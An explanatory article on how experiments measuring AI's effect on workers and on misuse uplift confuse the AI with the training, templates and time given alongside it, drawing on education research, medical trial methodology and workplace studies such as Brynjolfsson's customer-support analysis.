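# Method-versus-medium confounds in studies of AI assistance at work and of misuse uplift

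## What is the method-versus-medium confound?

A method-versus-medium confound occurs when the groups in an experiment differ in both the technology that delivers help and the help itself, so researchers cannot tell which one caused the difference in results. The medium is the technology, here an AI system. The method is the help and its conditions: instructions, workflow, feedback, practice and time. Educational researchers have argued about this problem since the 1980s. It now also affects experiments on how much AI systems help people at work and how much they might help someone carry out a harmful task, such as making a biological weapon.

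Suppose an insurance company wants to know whether a chatbot improves its claims handlers' reports. It picks half of its 200 handlers at random and gives them the chatbot, a one-hour course and a report template. The other half carry on as before. A month later, assessors who do not know who wrote which report give the first group clearly higher marks. The company concludes that the chatbot works and buys licences for everyone.

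The marks are compatible with several explanations. The chatbot may have produced the gain, but the template alone may have done so by reminding people what a report has to contain, and a template is very easy to copy. The instructor may have spent half the course explaining what assessors look for. Staff may also have tried harder because they knew management had picked them for something new.

The company ran a randomised controlled trial, an experiment that assigns people by chance to either a treatment group, which gets the thing being tested, or a control group, which doesn't. People who volunteer to use a chatbot may already be keener or better writers, and random assignment tends to spread them evenly across the groups. A confound is any other difference between the groups that could also explain the result. Randomisation protects against confounds that people bring with them, but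 not against those an experimenter adds afterwards, such as a template that only one group receives. The trial measures the combined effect of the chatbot, course and template (a treatment bundle), which may be the only figure a company needs if it plans to roll out all three, but it would be a mistake to attribute the whole effect to the chatbot.

### Clark, Kozma and the replaceability test

The educational psychologist Richard Clark set out the problem in 1983, after reviewing experiments comparing teaching media. When a new medium seemed to teach better, he attributed the result to the teaching method or content introduced with it. He argued that media were "mere vehicles that deliver instruction", with no more effect on achievement than a grocery delivery truck has on its customers' nutrition.

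In a 1994 article, *Media Will Never Influence Learning*, Clark added the replaceability test. When a medium appears to have caused a gain, Clark proposed checking whether another medium, or another set of features, would have led to a similar gain. If so, the cause must lie in something the two have in common. Clark challenged colleagues to find a single case, in a well-designed study, where no replacement would produce a similar gain. For the insurance company, the test would be whether a printed template and an hour with an instructor could raise the marks as much as the full package did. Clark claimed that no particular medium is necessary for learning, but accepted that media differ in cost and efficiency, and held that designers should pick the cheaper of two that work equally well.

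Robert Kozma, another educational researcher, replied to the 1983 argument in 1991. He argued that media differ in what they can represent and process, and that these capabilities can affect learning when a teaching method uses them. *Will Media Influence Learning?* (Kozma, 1994) developed this reply using the example of ThinkerTools, a computer program for teaching Newton's laws of motion. Pupils pushed a dot around the screen with a joystick, and the dot moved as the laws require. A textbook can describe that motion but not respond to a pupil's push. After two months of daily lessons, 42 sixth graders were better at predicting how forces move real objects than high-school students who were about six years older and had just finished a conventional mechanics course. Kozma concluded that good teaching exploits what a medium can do, so it is a mistake to separate method from medium: "If media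 are going to influence learning, method must be confounded with medium."

The ThinkerTools case is weak evidence against Clark, though. The pupils also debated in small groups, worked through a graded series of problems and had a teacher who asked them for predictions, and Kozma granted that all this contributed. Kozma's other example, the Jasper Woodbury series of video stories for teaching mathematics, isolates the medium even less. Pupils who solved problems inside the story averaged 58% on a new video problem, against 29% for a control group that practised on ordinary word problems. Both groups had watched the video, so they differed in teaching rather than medium, and the result illustrates Clark's view better than Kozma's. Kozma did call for a study that would present the same story in text and in video.

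Clark and Kozma were partly answering different questions. Clark asked whether any other medium could carry the method, and Kozma asked what a given medium makes practical. A patient colleague at the next desk could answer everything a claims handler types into a chatbot, at any hour, so the chatbot is replaceable by Clark's test. But no insurer would hire 100 such colleagues, so although immediate answers to any question are a method, they are available at this scale only because of the medium. A reasonable compromise is to hold constant whatever help people could easily get without AI and count the rest as the AI's contribution, though exactly what counts as easy to get is open to dispute.

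### How often the confound occurs

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers ran many classroom experiments with it, and meta-analyses soon combined the results into single estimates of its effect. Deng and colleagues estimated that it improved students' academic performance by an average of 0.70 standard deviations, and Wang and Fan estimated 0.87. Taken at face value, either figure would mean that a general-purpose chatbot helps students more than software designed purely for tutoring.

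Weidlich, Gasevic and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in Education*, doubted that such figures had a clear meaning. They argued that a study can support a causal claim only if it describes exactly what the treatment group did, describes what the control group did, and uses a valid measure of learning. They audited a subset of the experiments behind Deng's estimate, and only a small minority met all three requirements. They concluded that the pooled figure might overstate or understate the benefit.

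A later, larger audit, *Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026), examined all 62 studies in Deng's meta-analysis, which yielded 63 comparisons because one study had two control groups. It also examined 46 comparisons from Wang and Fan, whose paper the journal's editor retracted in April 2026 over discrepancies in the analysis. Two people independently coded every comparison using three checks.

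To pass the check on method, a study had to give both groups the same general kind of help. If ChatGPT gave one group feedback, the control group also had to get feedback from another source. One study passed by having students discuss a topic either with ChatGPT or with a teacher trained to teach through dialogue. A study would fail if one group solved problems with ChatGPT while the other solved them with no help. The check on practice was whether both groups had practiced equally for the kind of task in the final test. The check on time was whether they had spent equally long learning the material.

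| Check (comparisons from Deng's meta-analysis) | Matched | Not matched | Too little information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method (63 comparisons) | 11 | 19 | 33 |
| Practice (48 that tested learning directly) | 14 | 6 | 28 |
| Time (63, with "likely" codes included) | 21 | 4 | 38 |

Only 6 of the 63 comparisons clearly passed all three checks. Another 37 would pass if every unreported feature (the right-hand column of the table) had matched, so they were not necessarily confounded. The remaining 20 had at least one difference that the coders could see. On this coding, the share of properly controlled comparisons is between 10% and 68%, and the published reports do not allow a narrower estimate. The figures for Wang and Fan are similar, at 3 of 46, or 29 if unreported features are assumed to have matched, but they are hardly independent confirmation because most of the studies appear in both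 meta-analyses.

When the coders could see a difference in method, it nearly always favoured the ChatGPT group. That group had the richer help in 18 of the 19 unmatched comparisons, and all six cases of unequal practice also favoured it. This pattern is stronger evidence of bias than the low pass rate, which partly reflects poor reporting.

Lawson and colleagues then examined the results of only those comparisons that tested what students could do unaided. The ChatGPT group did better in 27 of them. One of the 27 was clearly comparable on all three checks, 11 were clearly not, and 15 gave too little information to tell. Of the nine comparisons that found no significant difference, none was clearly comparable and seven could not be classified. A study that finds no benefit may have given its control group better teaching or its ChatGPT group poor instructions, and readers usually cannot tell.

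The audit depends on judgement. In an early round, the coders agreed on only about 60% of their codes. They then dropped two troublesome categories, one of which was whether the lesson content matched, and widened the category on method. Agreement rose to just over 80%. The final scheme is lenient about method. It counts any form of feedback as a match for any other, and it treats personalised answers as a feature of ChatGPT rather than a confound. That concedes a good deal to Kozma. The scheme is stricter about time, and Lawson and colleagues acknowledge that this check could hide a benefit if ChatGPT brings students to the same level sooner.

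### From classrooms to paid work and misuse

Some of this changes at work. Lawson and colleagues set aside seven of Deng's comparisons because students could use ChatGPT during the final test, so it no longer measured what they had learned. An employer, however, usually wants to measure how well staff perform with the tool. Clark's thesis was about learning, whereas a chatbot that drafts a claims report is doing part of the job rather than delivering a lesson. In *Why Media Matter*, Locatis (2007) drew on studies of telemedicine, in which clinicians work at a distance, to argue that media do affect how experts perform.

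Studies of AI at work, like those in the classroom, need to compare like with like. At work, the method includes the template, the suggested workflow, feedback from a manager, practice on similar tasks and the hours allowed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations, recommends keeping conditions identical except for access to the AI, and warns against combining the AI with extra training or a better interface. An experiment can then determine whether a control group could do as well with the same guidance and no AI (a matched-guidance control).

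Researchers who study misuse worry that an AI system might enable a person to do serious harm that they could not otherwise do. In a study, beginners might plan or carry out laboratory work that stands in for producing a dangerous virus. The medium is again the AI, and the method might include coaching in how to phrase requests, a written plan, or weeks of practice. If only the AI group gets the coaching, some of the danger attributed to the model may come from the coaching. If beginners get no instruction, they may use the model badly, and the study will then underestimate the help that a practised attacker could get.

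Clark's test also needs more care here than in a classroom. The AI adds little risk if a web search would serve an attacker equally well. If the only equivalent is a private tutor with a doctorate in virology, the AI is still replaceable in Clark's sense, but it may add a lot of risk because very few would-be attackers have such a tutor.

Uplift is the change in human performance, whether positive, zero or negative, that access to an AI system causes relative to a stated comparison. A human uplift study is an experiment, usually randomised, that measures this change. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 specialists who had run such studies in fields including biosecurity, cybersecurity, education and labour. They call the term a misnomer because some studies find that AI does not improve performance. Organisations also use the word differently.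 According to *Principles and Guidelines*, OpenAI has used it for improvements from one version of a model to the next, which involves no comparison between people.

The size of an uplift depends on what it is measured against, which can be the control condition or the baseline. The control condition is what the comparison group in a particular study gets and what the researchers forbid it to use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that in misuse studies this is often basic internet access without AI tools. The baseline is the reference point against which someone draws a conclusion, and it may differ from the control condition. For example, the insurance company's control group had no chatbot. If most of the company's claims handlers already use a free one on their phones, the baseline for the decision about licences is staff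 with the free chatbot, and the trial did not measure how well they write.

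## What does a comparison of assisted and unassisted people measure?

The insurance company gave half its claims handlers a chatbot, a course and a template, and gave the other half nothing new. Listing every combination of the three that the company could have tried helps show what the difference between the two groups' marks measures.

Let Y(a, g) be the mark a handler's report would get, where a is 1 if the handler has the AI and 0 if not, and g is 1 if the handler has the guidance (the template and the instructor's advice on what assessors look for) and 0 if not. Each handler has four possible marks: Y(0,0) with neither, Y(0,1) with guidance only, Y(1,0) with AI only and Y(1,1) with both. Nobody can observe all four for the same person writing the same report. With random assignment, though, one group's average mark can stand in for the average another group would have scored under the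 same conditions. From here on, Y(a, g) means an average.

### Splitting the gain

Suppose the four averages, in marks out of 100, are as follows.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Without guidance | 50 | 60 |
| With guidance | 58 | 72 |

The company's trial had only two groups, so it found the 50 and the 72 and reported a gain of 22 points. The AI alone adds 10 points and the guidance alone adds 8, which makes 18. The other 4 points appear only when handlers have both, and statisticians call this extra the interaction. In general:

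Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)] + [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)] + [Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)]

22 = 10 + 8 + 4

The interaction between a template and a chatbot can be positive because people can use the template to decide what to ask the chatbot for. It can also be negative if the chatbot would include the right contents in a claims report anyway, because the template then adds less for people who have the chatbot than for people who don't.

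The AI adds 10 points for handlers without guidance (60 − 50) and 14 points for handlers with it (72 − 58). In a workforce where half the staff already have the guidance, the AI would add 12 points on average. These figures are no reason to credit the 4-point difference to the AI rather than to the guidance, since it appears only when handlers have both.

A trial with only these two groups cannot separate the effect of the guidance from the effect of the chatbot. The company would have seen the same averages of 50 and 72 if guidance alone had raised the average to 75 and the chatbot had then lowered it to 72. In that case, the chatbot would have made reports worse despite the overall gain of 22 points. To rule this out, the company needs a third group with guidance but no AI.

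The size of an interaction also depends on how researchers express the effect. Studies of misuse often count how many people complete a task and report a risk ratio, the success rate in the AI group divided by the success rate in the control group. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives invented figures for a drug and a gene. Applied to AI and guidance, they would mean that 2% of people succeed with neither, 4% with guidance alone, 5% with AI alone and 10% with both. The AI multiplies the success rate by 2.5 whether or not people have guidance, so there is no interaction on the ratio scale. But the AI adds 30 successes per 1,000 people without guidance and 60 per 1,000 with it.

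The two scales can give opposite results. In real data that VanderWeele and Knol use, the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor were exposed to asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. The combined risk is about 3 percentage points higher than if the separate effects were added, but lower than if they were multiplied. VanderWeele and Knol recommend looking at both scales, and they consider differences more relevant to public health because they show how many cases an intervention would prevent. The same reasoning applies to misuse, where the number of extra successes matters more than the ratio.

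### Training that needs the AI and guidance that doesn't

Y(0,1) only makes sense for guidance that people can use without the AI. The insurance company's course covered what assessors look for, which is task guidance that a control group could have used without the chatbot. The course might also have covered how to phrase a request to the chatbot and how to check its answers, which is AI-use training and would not have helped people who had no chatbot.

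AI-use training has roughly no effect by itself, so it contributes only through its interaction with the AI. If the company had offered only this kind of training, the four averages might have been 50 with neither, 50 with training alone, 60 with AI alone and 72 with both. The gain of 22 would then split into 10 for the AI, 0 for the training and 12 for the interaction. All 22 points could fairly be called the AI's effect for people who know how to use it, because no one could have gained any of them without the AI. But a company that bought the chatbot and skipped the training would gain only 10 points. With task guidance, by contrast, the control group could have gained 8 of the 22 points without the AI.

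Real courses mix training in AI use with guidance on the task itself. An instructor might teach handlers to ask the chatbot, "Check my report against these eight points." The eight points are task guidance, even though the instruction looks like AI-use training, because a handler could go through them without the chatbot. A fair comparison would therefore give the control group the list too. A practical way to sort such material is to remove the AI from the instruction and see whether anything useful is left.

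Researchers can also give the training to everyone. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) describes a Google trial in which all the software developers learned to use the company's AI coding tools. The researchers then randomly assigned them to do the same task with the AI features on or off. They had offered the training partly as an incentive to take part. If g stands for the training, the trial measured Y(1,1) − Y(0,1), the effect of AI on trained developers. The effect on untrained developers, Y(1,0) − Y(0,0), might be quite different.

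This gap matters for forecasts. One of the specialists whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift among complete novices, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning about generative AI. Another complained that studies often confuse how well people use AI now with how well they would use it after a few more years of practice. A trial with untrained volunteers mostly measures how well people use AI now.

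### Differences that the AI itself causes

The company chose to hand out the template, so it could have given it to both groups or to neither. Other differences arise because of the chatbot. Suppose both groups have the same deadline, but handlers with the chatbot spend longer on each report because it keeps suggesting points to check. The extra time is a mediator, meaning that the chatbot changes how long handlers spend and that time affects their marks. Better marks that come from the extra time are part of the chatbot's effect. If the company had instead given the chatbot group a later deadline, the extra time would be a confound.

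Adjusting for differences in how long the groups spent can make the result of a good experiment misleading, whether analysts compare only people who took equally long or add time to a statistical model. For example, the chatbot without guidance raised the average mark from 50 to 60. Suppose that half of each group are strong writers and half are weak.

| | Without chatbot | With chatbot |
|---|---|---|
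| Strong writers | 60 marks, one hour | 65 marks, one hour |
| Weak writers | 40 marks, two hours | 55 marks, one hour |
| Average mark | 50 | 60 |
| Average mark of reports that took one hour | 60 | 60 |

The chatbot helps everybody, and it helps weak writers most. But an analyst who compares only the reports that took an hour finds no benefit, because everyone finishes in an hour with the chatbot and only strong writers do without it. The analyst is therefore comparing strong unassisted writers with a mixture of strong and weak assisted ones, which undoes the balance that random assignment created.

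*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) explains the problem with an imaginary civics class meant to raise voter turnout. If researchers adjust for pupils' interest in politics, measured after the class, they compare pupils who stayed uninterested despite the class with pupils who were uninterested without it. Pupils who stay uninterested even after a class are probably the least likely to vote anyway, so a useful class can appear to reduce turnout. The bias can go in either direction and be of any size, and a larger sample doesn't remove it. Montgomery and colleagues also checked 75 articles reporting experiments in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014, and found that 35 had made this mistake by adjusting for, or selecting people by, something the treatment could have changed.

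Sorting people by a trait they had before the experiment is safer. A company that wants to know whether weak writers benefit more from a chatbot should test writing skill before giving anyone access. But asking questions beforehand can change how people respond to the treatment. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off.

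Researchers can measure the effect of assistance at equal working time by having everyone work for exactly one hour. The result then does not describe people who are free to stop early or carry on, as most employees are.

Without random assignment, time spent working may be both a confound and a mediator. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, studied 43 weeks of data on 16,223 Microsoft engineers who used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, to varying degrees. Engineers might use Copilot most in the weeks when they work hardest, and would then produce more in those weeks even if Copilot did nothing. Heilman and colleagues therefore adjusted for time spent coding and browsing, and estimated how many more pull requests (sets of code changes put forward for merging) engineers complete with Copilot in the same coding time. But Copilot may also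 change how long people spend coding, and the adjustment would then remove part of its effect. Heilman and colleagues say that they are estimating efficiency, and the result shouldn't be read as Copilot's total effect on output.

### When the whole bundle is the right thing to measure

An employer could reasonably object that this confound doesn't matter. The insurance company plans to give every handler the chatbot, the course and the template, so it needs to know only their combined effect, which is 22 points. A regulator might make a similar argument about attackers, who will use a model along with any manuals and forum posts they can find. Nobody outside a laboratory uses AI by itself, so an experiment that isolates its effect may describe a situation that never occurs.

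This objection also arose in medical statistics, where Schwartz and Lellouch (1967), in *Explanatory and pragmatic attitudes in therapeutic trials*, distinguished trials that test how a treatment works (explanatory) from trials that help someone choose between treatments (pragmatic). Their hypothetical example, recounted in the James Lind Library's *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials*, compares radiotherapy alone with radiotherapy after 30 days of a drug meant to make a cancer more sensitive to it. To test whether the drug sensitises the cancer, doctors should make the control group wait 30 days too, so that both groups have radiotherapy at the same point. If they want to know which plan is better for patients, they should treat the control group at once, because a doctor who had decided against the drug would have no reason to delay radiotherapy.

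The same choice arises if the insurance company's course takes a whole day. In an explanatory trial, the control group would also spend a day with an instructor and learn the same things about claims reports, but without the chatbot. In a pragmatic trial, the control group would spend the day handling claims, as it would if the company bought nothing. Both designs are sound, but they can give different answers.

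Pragmatic trials also count people's beliefs as part of the treatment, whereas explanatory trials try to remove their influence, for example with a placebo. The James Lind Library gives the example of Franz Mesmer, who claimed to heal people with "animal magnetism" in eighteenth-century Paris. Mesmer proposed comparing his patients with similar patients treated by ordinary doctors, with every patient knowing which treatment they were getting. A royal commission instead ran a blinded test and found no evidence that animal magnetism existed. Mesmer's patients might well have felt better than the others, which would have been a reason to visit him but wouldn't have shown that magnetism was real. Similarly, a company can have good reason to buy a bundle while being wrong about which part of it works.

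The objection therefore holds if the decision is about the same bundle that the trial tested, and if the control group received what people would otherwise have had. But many decisions involve only part of the bundle. In the worked example, the right figure depends on what the company is considering.

| Decision | Comparison | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Give chatbot and guidance to staff who have neither | Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) | 22 |
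| Give the chatbot to staff who already have the guidance | Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) | 14 |
| Give the chatbot alone to staff who have neither | Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | 10 |
| Give the guidance alone to staff who have neither | Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) | 8 |

A regulator deciding whether to restrict a model usually faces the decision in the second row, because a restriction takes away the AI but leaves the manuals and forum posts. If attackers already have that guidance, their average falls from 72 to 58 rather than to 50, so a study of the whole bundle would overstate the restriction's effect.

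Even a decision about "the chatbot and the course" can be ambiguous, because both come in many versions. In *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, VanderWeele and Hernan (2011) discuss surgery, where results depend on the surgeon. A patient who can't choose the surgeon needs to know the average result across surgeons, and so does a health service, since its best surgeon can't perform every operation. The paper shows that an ordinary randomised trial estimates this average even if nobody records who operated on whom. The estimate holds for the mix of surgeons in the trial, so a hospital with a different mix may get different results.

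For the same reason, VanderWeele and Hernan consider it ambiguous to say that "treatment is on average better than control". A version of the control that few people receive might beat every version of the treatment. Suppose that five of the insurance company's 100 control handlers use an old checklist and average 75 marks. They hardly affect their group's average, so the trial still favours the chatbot bundle at 72. If the checklist, rather than talent, explains their marks, the company would do better to give everyone the checklist than the chatbot bundle.

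The case for using averages is weaker for AI than for surgery, because skilled surgeons are scarce while anyone can copy a good set of prompts. If a few participants discover an effective way to use a model, the average across all participants may predict next month's results fairly well but predict results poorly once the method has spread. This is a serious limitation for studies of misuse, because an attacker can look for the most effective method and ignore the rest.

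### Being offered AI and using it

The example so far assumes that every handler with access to the chatbot uses it. In practice, some will try it once and go back to their old routine, and the company must decide whether to count them.

An intention-to-treat analysis counts everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they used the tool, which keeps the groups comparable. It measures the effect of offering AI, which suits an employer, who can buy licences but can't be sure that staff will use them. The estimate is usually smaller than the effect of use because, as *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) points out, people who don't adopt the tool dilute it. If the chatbot adds 10 points for those who use it and 60% of handlers do, the offer adds 6 points on average.

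Dropping the non-users to get a larger estimated effect repeats the mistake of adjusting for time. People who persist with a chatbot may be more diligent than people who give up, and no one can identify the equally diligent members of the control group. Medical researchers learned this from the Anturane Reinfarction Trial, a study of a heart drug. According to the James Lind Library, the results sent to the US drug regulator left out some patients. When a statistician put them back, the drug's benefit was no longer statistically significant, and regulators came to insist on intention-to-treat analysis.

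A sounder way to estimate the effect of use is to divide the effect of the offer by the share of people who took it up. This works if the offer helps people only by getting them to use the chatbot and nobody in the control group uses it. In the example, 6 divided by 0.6 gives back the 10 points. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in the customer service operations of the Chinese company Alibaba, uses a more elaborate form of this method. The researchers randomly gave some agents access to an AI assistant, and used that random access to estimate the effect of use among agents who used the assistant because they had access. The main worry, which the researchers acknowledge, is that access might affect agents even when they don't use the assistant's suggestions.

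A treatment bundle makes this worry much worse. Suppose the insurance company sends the template to everyone in the chatbot group, and again 60% use the chatbot. Those who use it gain 22 points from the chatbot and template together, and the rest gain 8 from the template alone, so the group gains 16.4 points on average. Dividing by 0.6 gives an estimate of about 27 points for the effect of using the chatbot. That is more than any handler gained, and almost twice the 14 points that the chatbot adds for someone who has the template.

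Paskov and colleagues use a definition of uplift that covers "access to and/or use of" an AI system, so two studies can both report uplift but measure different things. An employer deciding whether to buy licences will usually want the effect of offering access. For misuse, the effect of use is often more relevant, because a volunteer might abandon AI after ten minutes but an attacker who has decided to rely on it won't. However, the division above gives the effect of use only for the kind of people who took up the offer in the study, and they may have had more to gain from AI than those who ignored it.

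## How much of the gain at work comes from training people to use the AI?

Training can persuade more people to use an AI system and help them use it better. In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) tested the effect of training separately from that of access. They randomly assigned 164 law students to three groups for an issue-spotting exam, in which students read a set of facts and identify the legal questions it raises. One group had no AI. Another could use a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, if they wished. The third had the same choice and about ten minutes of training.

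Among students with access to the AI, 41% of those who were trained used it, compared with 26% of those who were not. Trained students scored 0.27 grade points higher than untrained students with access, or about a third of a letter grade (p = 0.027, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise about 3% of the time if training had no effect). Access without training did not improve grades, and untrained students with access wrote shorter answers than students with no AI. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the paper, lists average grades of 2.29 with no AI, 2.25 with untrained access and 2.52 with trained access.

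Chen and Bao might have credited the trained group's 0.23-point gain to the AI if they had left out the group with untrained access, or concluded that the AI was useless for this kind of work if they had left out the trained group. But only about a quarter of the untrained students used the AI, so even a benefit of half a grade point per user would have raised that group's average by just 0.13 points, which a trial of this size could easily miss. The reported p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.24 points for the effect of training, so that effect could be anything from about 0.03 to 0.51 points. If the comparison between trained access and no AI is about as precise, its 0.23-point gain could be due to chance.

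### More users or better users

Comparing trained users with untrained users would not show whether training made people better at using the AI, because training also changed who used it. Chen and Bao therefore used principal stratification, a method that sorts people by what they would do under each condition rather than by what they did. If training puts nobody off using the AI, about 26% of the students would use it with or without training, about 15% would use it only after training, and about 59% would not use it either way.

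A student's type is fixed before the experiment starts, so comparing students of the same type avoids the bias that comes from sorting people by their later behaviour. But researchers cannot observe a student's type. The 41% who used the AI after training are a mixture of students who would have used it anyway and students who used it because of the training, and separating the two groups requires further assumptions.

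The effect of training is an average over the three types:

0.27 = 0.26 × (gain for those who would use the AI anyway) + 0.15 × (gain for those who use it only after training) + 0.59 × (gain for those who use it in neither case)

Chen and Bao's best estimates suggest that training worked mainly by adding users, though the confidence intervals are wide. If only the new users benefited, they would have had to gain an average of 1.8 grade points, or nearly two letter grades. Such a large gain from ten minutes of training and a chatbot seems doubtful, especially since students who used the AI without training do not seem to have gained much. If all trained users benefited equally, each would have gained about 0.66 points, which is more plausible. The true effect of training may also be smaller than the estimated 0.27 points, or some of the benefit may have gone to students who never opened the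 AI.

Even if the new users account for the whole gain, using the AI may not have been enough to produce it, because these students were trained at the same time as they started using it. A law firm that required AI use without training might get more users but no improvement in their work.

The experiment had no group that received training without AI. This would hardly matter if the ten minutes of training taught only AI use, but demonstrating a chatbot on an issue-spotting question can also show students what a good answer contains. A machine-written summary of a later version of the paper, PulseAugur's *GenAI training boosts legal analysis productivity*, lists stating the legal rules accurately among the trained students' strengths. The AI may have supplied those rules, or the training may have reminded students to state them. Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026), in *Training novices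 to think, or giving them LLMs?*, did include a group that received training without AI, but they taught causal reasoning rather than AI use.

An earlier trial with 60 law students avoided the problem by training everyone, as Google did in its trial with software developers. Legal Futures' *AI helps lawyers complete work quicker, study finds* reported that the students all learned to use OpenAI's GPT-4 and then did four legal tasks either with or without it. The AI made them much faster but improved quality only slightly and inconsistently.

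### The Boston Consulting Group experiment

Training made much less difference in an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe the experiment, whose results they first released in 2023, in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026). Consultants worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a prompting overview of videos and documents that illustrated effective ways to use it. AI systems have improved greatly since the experiment, so its results don't show which tasks AI can do now, but they still help show how the value of training depends on the task.

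About half the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 tasks, ranging from brainstorming to drafting a press release. Three people graded each answer from 1 to 10. The average grade was 4.38 without AI, 5.68 with GPT-4, and 5.86 with GPT-4 and the overview. The overview added 0.18 points, about 12% of the total gain. That difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.014), but the overview had no clear effect on how many tasks people completed or how quickly they worked.

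The other consultants had to advise a fictional company on which of its brands had the most growth potential. The researchers had designed this task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful guidance. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but interview notes included details that changed the answer. Without AI, 84% of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those with both GPT-4 and the overview.

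The gap of nearly 11 points between the two AI groups may be chance, since groups of this size give it a margin of error of about 12 points. But there is no sign that the overview protected people from the model's mistakes. Consultants who had the overview also finished soonest, averaging 26 minutes, compared with 31 for those with GPT-4 alone and 38 for those without AI, and their recommendations scored highest for coherence. One explanation is that the overview made people more willing to rely on GPT-4 without making them better at checking it.

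| Result | No AI | AI without training | AI with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Bao: law exam, grade points | 2.29 | 2.25 | 2.52 |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues: shoe tasks, quality from 1 to 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues: brand task, share correct | 84% | 71% | 60% |

The choice of tasks probably explains much of the contrast between the law exam and the shoe tasks. Dell'Acqua and colleagues pretested the shoe tasks to make sure GPT-4 gave useful, high-quality answers to straightforward prompts, so a lesson in prompting could add little. The 12% is therefore not a general estimate of how much training contributes.

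Many other experiments may have the same limitation. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) found in their review, *AI and jobs*, that over 70% of experimental studies used simple, well-defined tasks. They suggest that gains on such tasks may come partly from people submitting the AI's output unchanged, which takes very little skill. Training might matter more for complex work, which these experiments tend to leave out.

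### Customer support agents

In the best-known study of AI in an actual workplace, everyone who got access to the AI also got training. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) analysed data on 5,172 customer support agents at a large US software company. The agents, most of whom worked in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small businesses by chat. An AI assistant built on GPT-3 suggested replies and linked to relevant pages of the company's technical documentation. Agents could edit or ignore the suggestions.

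The company introduced the assistant mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the winter of 2021, giving agents access at different times, even within the same team. Managers chose who went first and tended to choose stronger agents. Agents who eventually got the assistant resolved 2.0 chats an hour before they had it and 2.5 with it, while agents who never got it resolved 1.7. Simply comparing 2.5 with 1.7 would suggest a gain of 47%.

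Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared how each agent's performance changed after gaining access with how other agents' performance changed over the same months, allowing for experience. Using this difference-in-differences method, they estimated a gain of 0.30 chats an hour, or 15%. The method relies on the assumption that the agents would have followed similar trends without the AI. As a check, they used the date when the first person in each team got access, which depends less on which individuals managers chose, and found a larger gain of 0.55 chats an hour. A small randomised pilot gave results similar to the main estimate, but the researchers had no data on its control group, so they compared the treated agents with all other agents who lacked the assistant.

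Less skilled and less experienced agents became about 30% more productive, and the least skilled fifth became 36% more productive. The most skilled fifth did not become significantly more productive, and the quality of their work fell slightly. After two months, new agents who had the assistant from the start were resolving 2.5 chats an hour, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach. In the first version of the paper, from 2023, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported slightly different gains, 14% overall and 34% for novices.

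Agents got access to the assistant only after a three-hour online session, and received no further training on the software. Two employees of the company that made the assistant led all the sessions. Both had worked in contact centres, so they may have given advice on handling customers as well as on using the software. No group received only the assistant or only the session, so the 15% gain is the effect of the two together.

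Software outages provide some indirect evidence about the effect of the training session. The assistant occasionally stopped giving suggestions for a few minutes to a few hours, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues examined how quickly agents finished chats during the larger outages. Agents who had recently gained access were not much faster than before they had the assistant, but after three months of access they were faster, even without suggestions. If advice from the session had caused the improvement, the gain should have appeared soon after the session and then faded or stayed level. Agents who had mostly ignored the assistant's suggestions showed no improvement during outages, although they had attended the same session.

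Both patterns suggest that agents learned from working with the assistant. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because outages were rare and the chats during them may have been unusual. Agents also appeared to save more time during outages (15% to 25%) than when the assistant was working (10% to 15%), which is hard to explain by learning alone. In addition, the data for individual chats covered only their length, so agents may have been finishing sooner without solving more problems.

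### Could a handbook spread the best agents' habits?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant spread the habits of the best agents. Its makers had trained it on past conversations, giving more weight to those of top performers. After it was introduced, less skilled agents began to word their messages more like skilled agents did. This would also explain why the best agents gained so little, since they already used the methods the assistant offered.

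The later Alibaba experiment, *Generative AI in Action*, found a similar pattern. Weaker agents' customer ratings rose most, while ratings for the top fifth fell and their customers had to get in touch again more often. But a good handbook would probably also help weak agents more than strong ones, so this pattern doesn't show that the AI was necessary.

A handbook could include some of the best agents' habits, such as asking more questions before proposing a solution to avoid solving the wrong problem, along with useful phrases for calming an angry customer. Agents had little such help before the assistant arrived. Their managers held short weekly coaching sessions, in which they often told agents to cut their handling time without explaining how. The study therefore compared the assistant with rather poor coaching, and better coaching might have produced part of the gain. The outage results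 also suggest this, because if agents kept working faster without the assistant, they had learned something that did not depend on having it.

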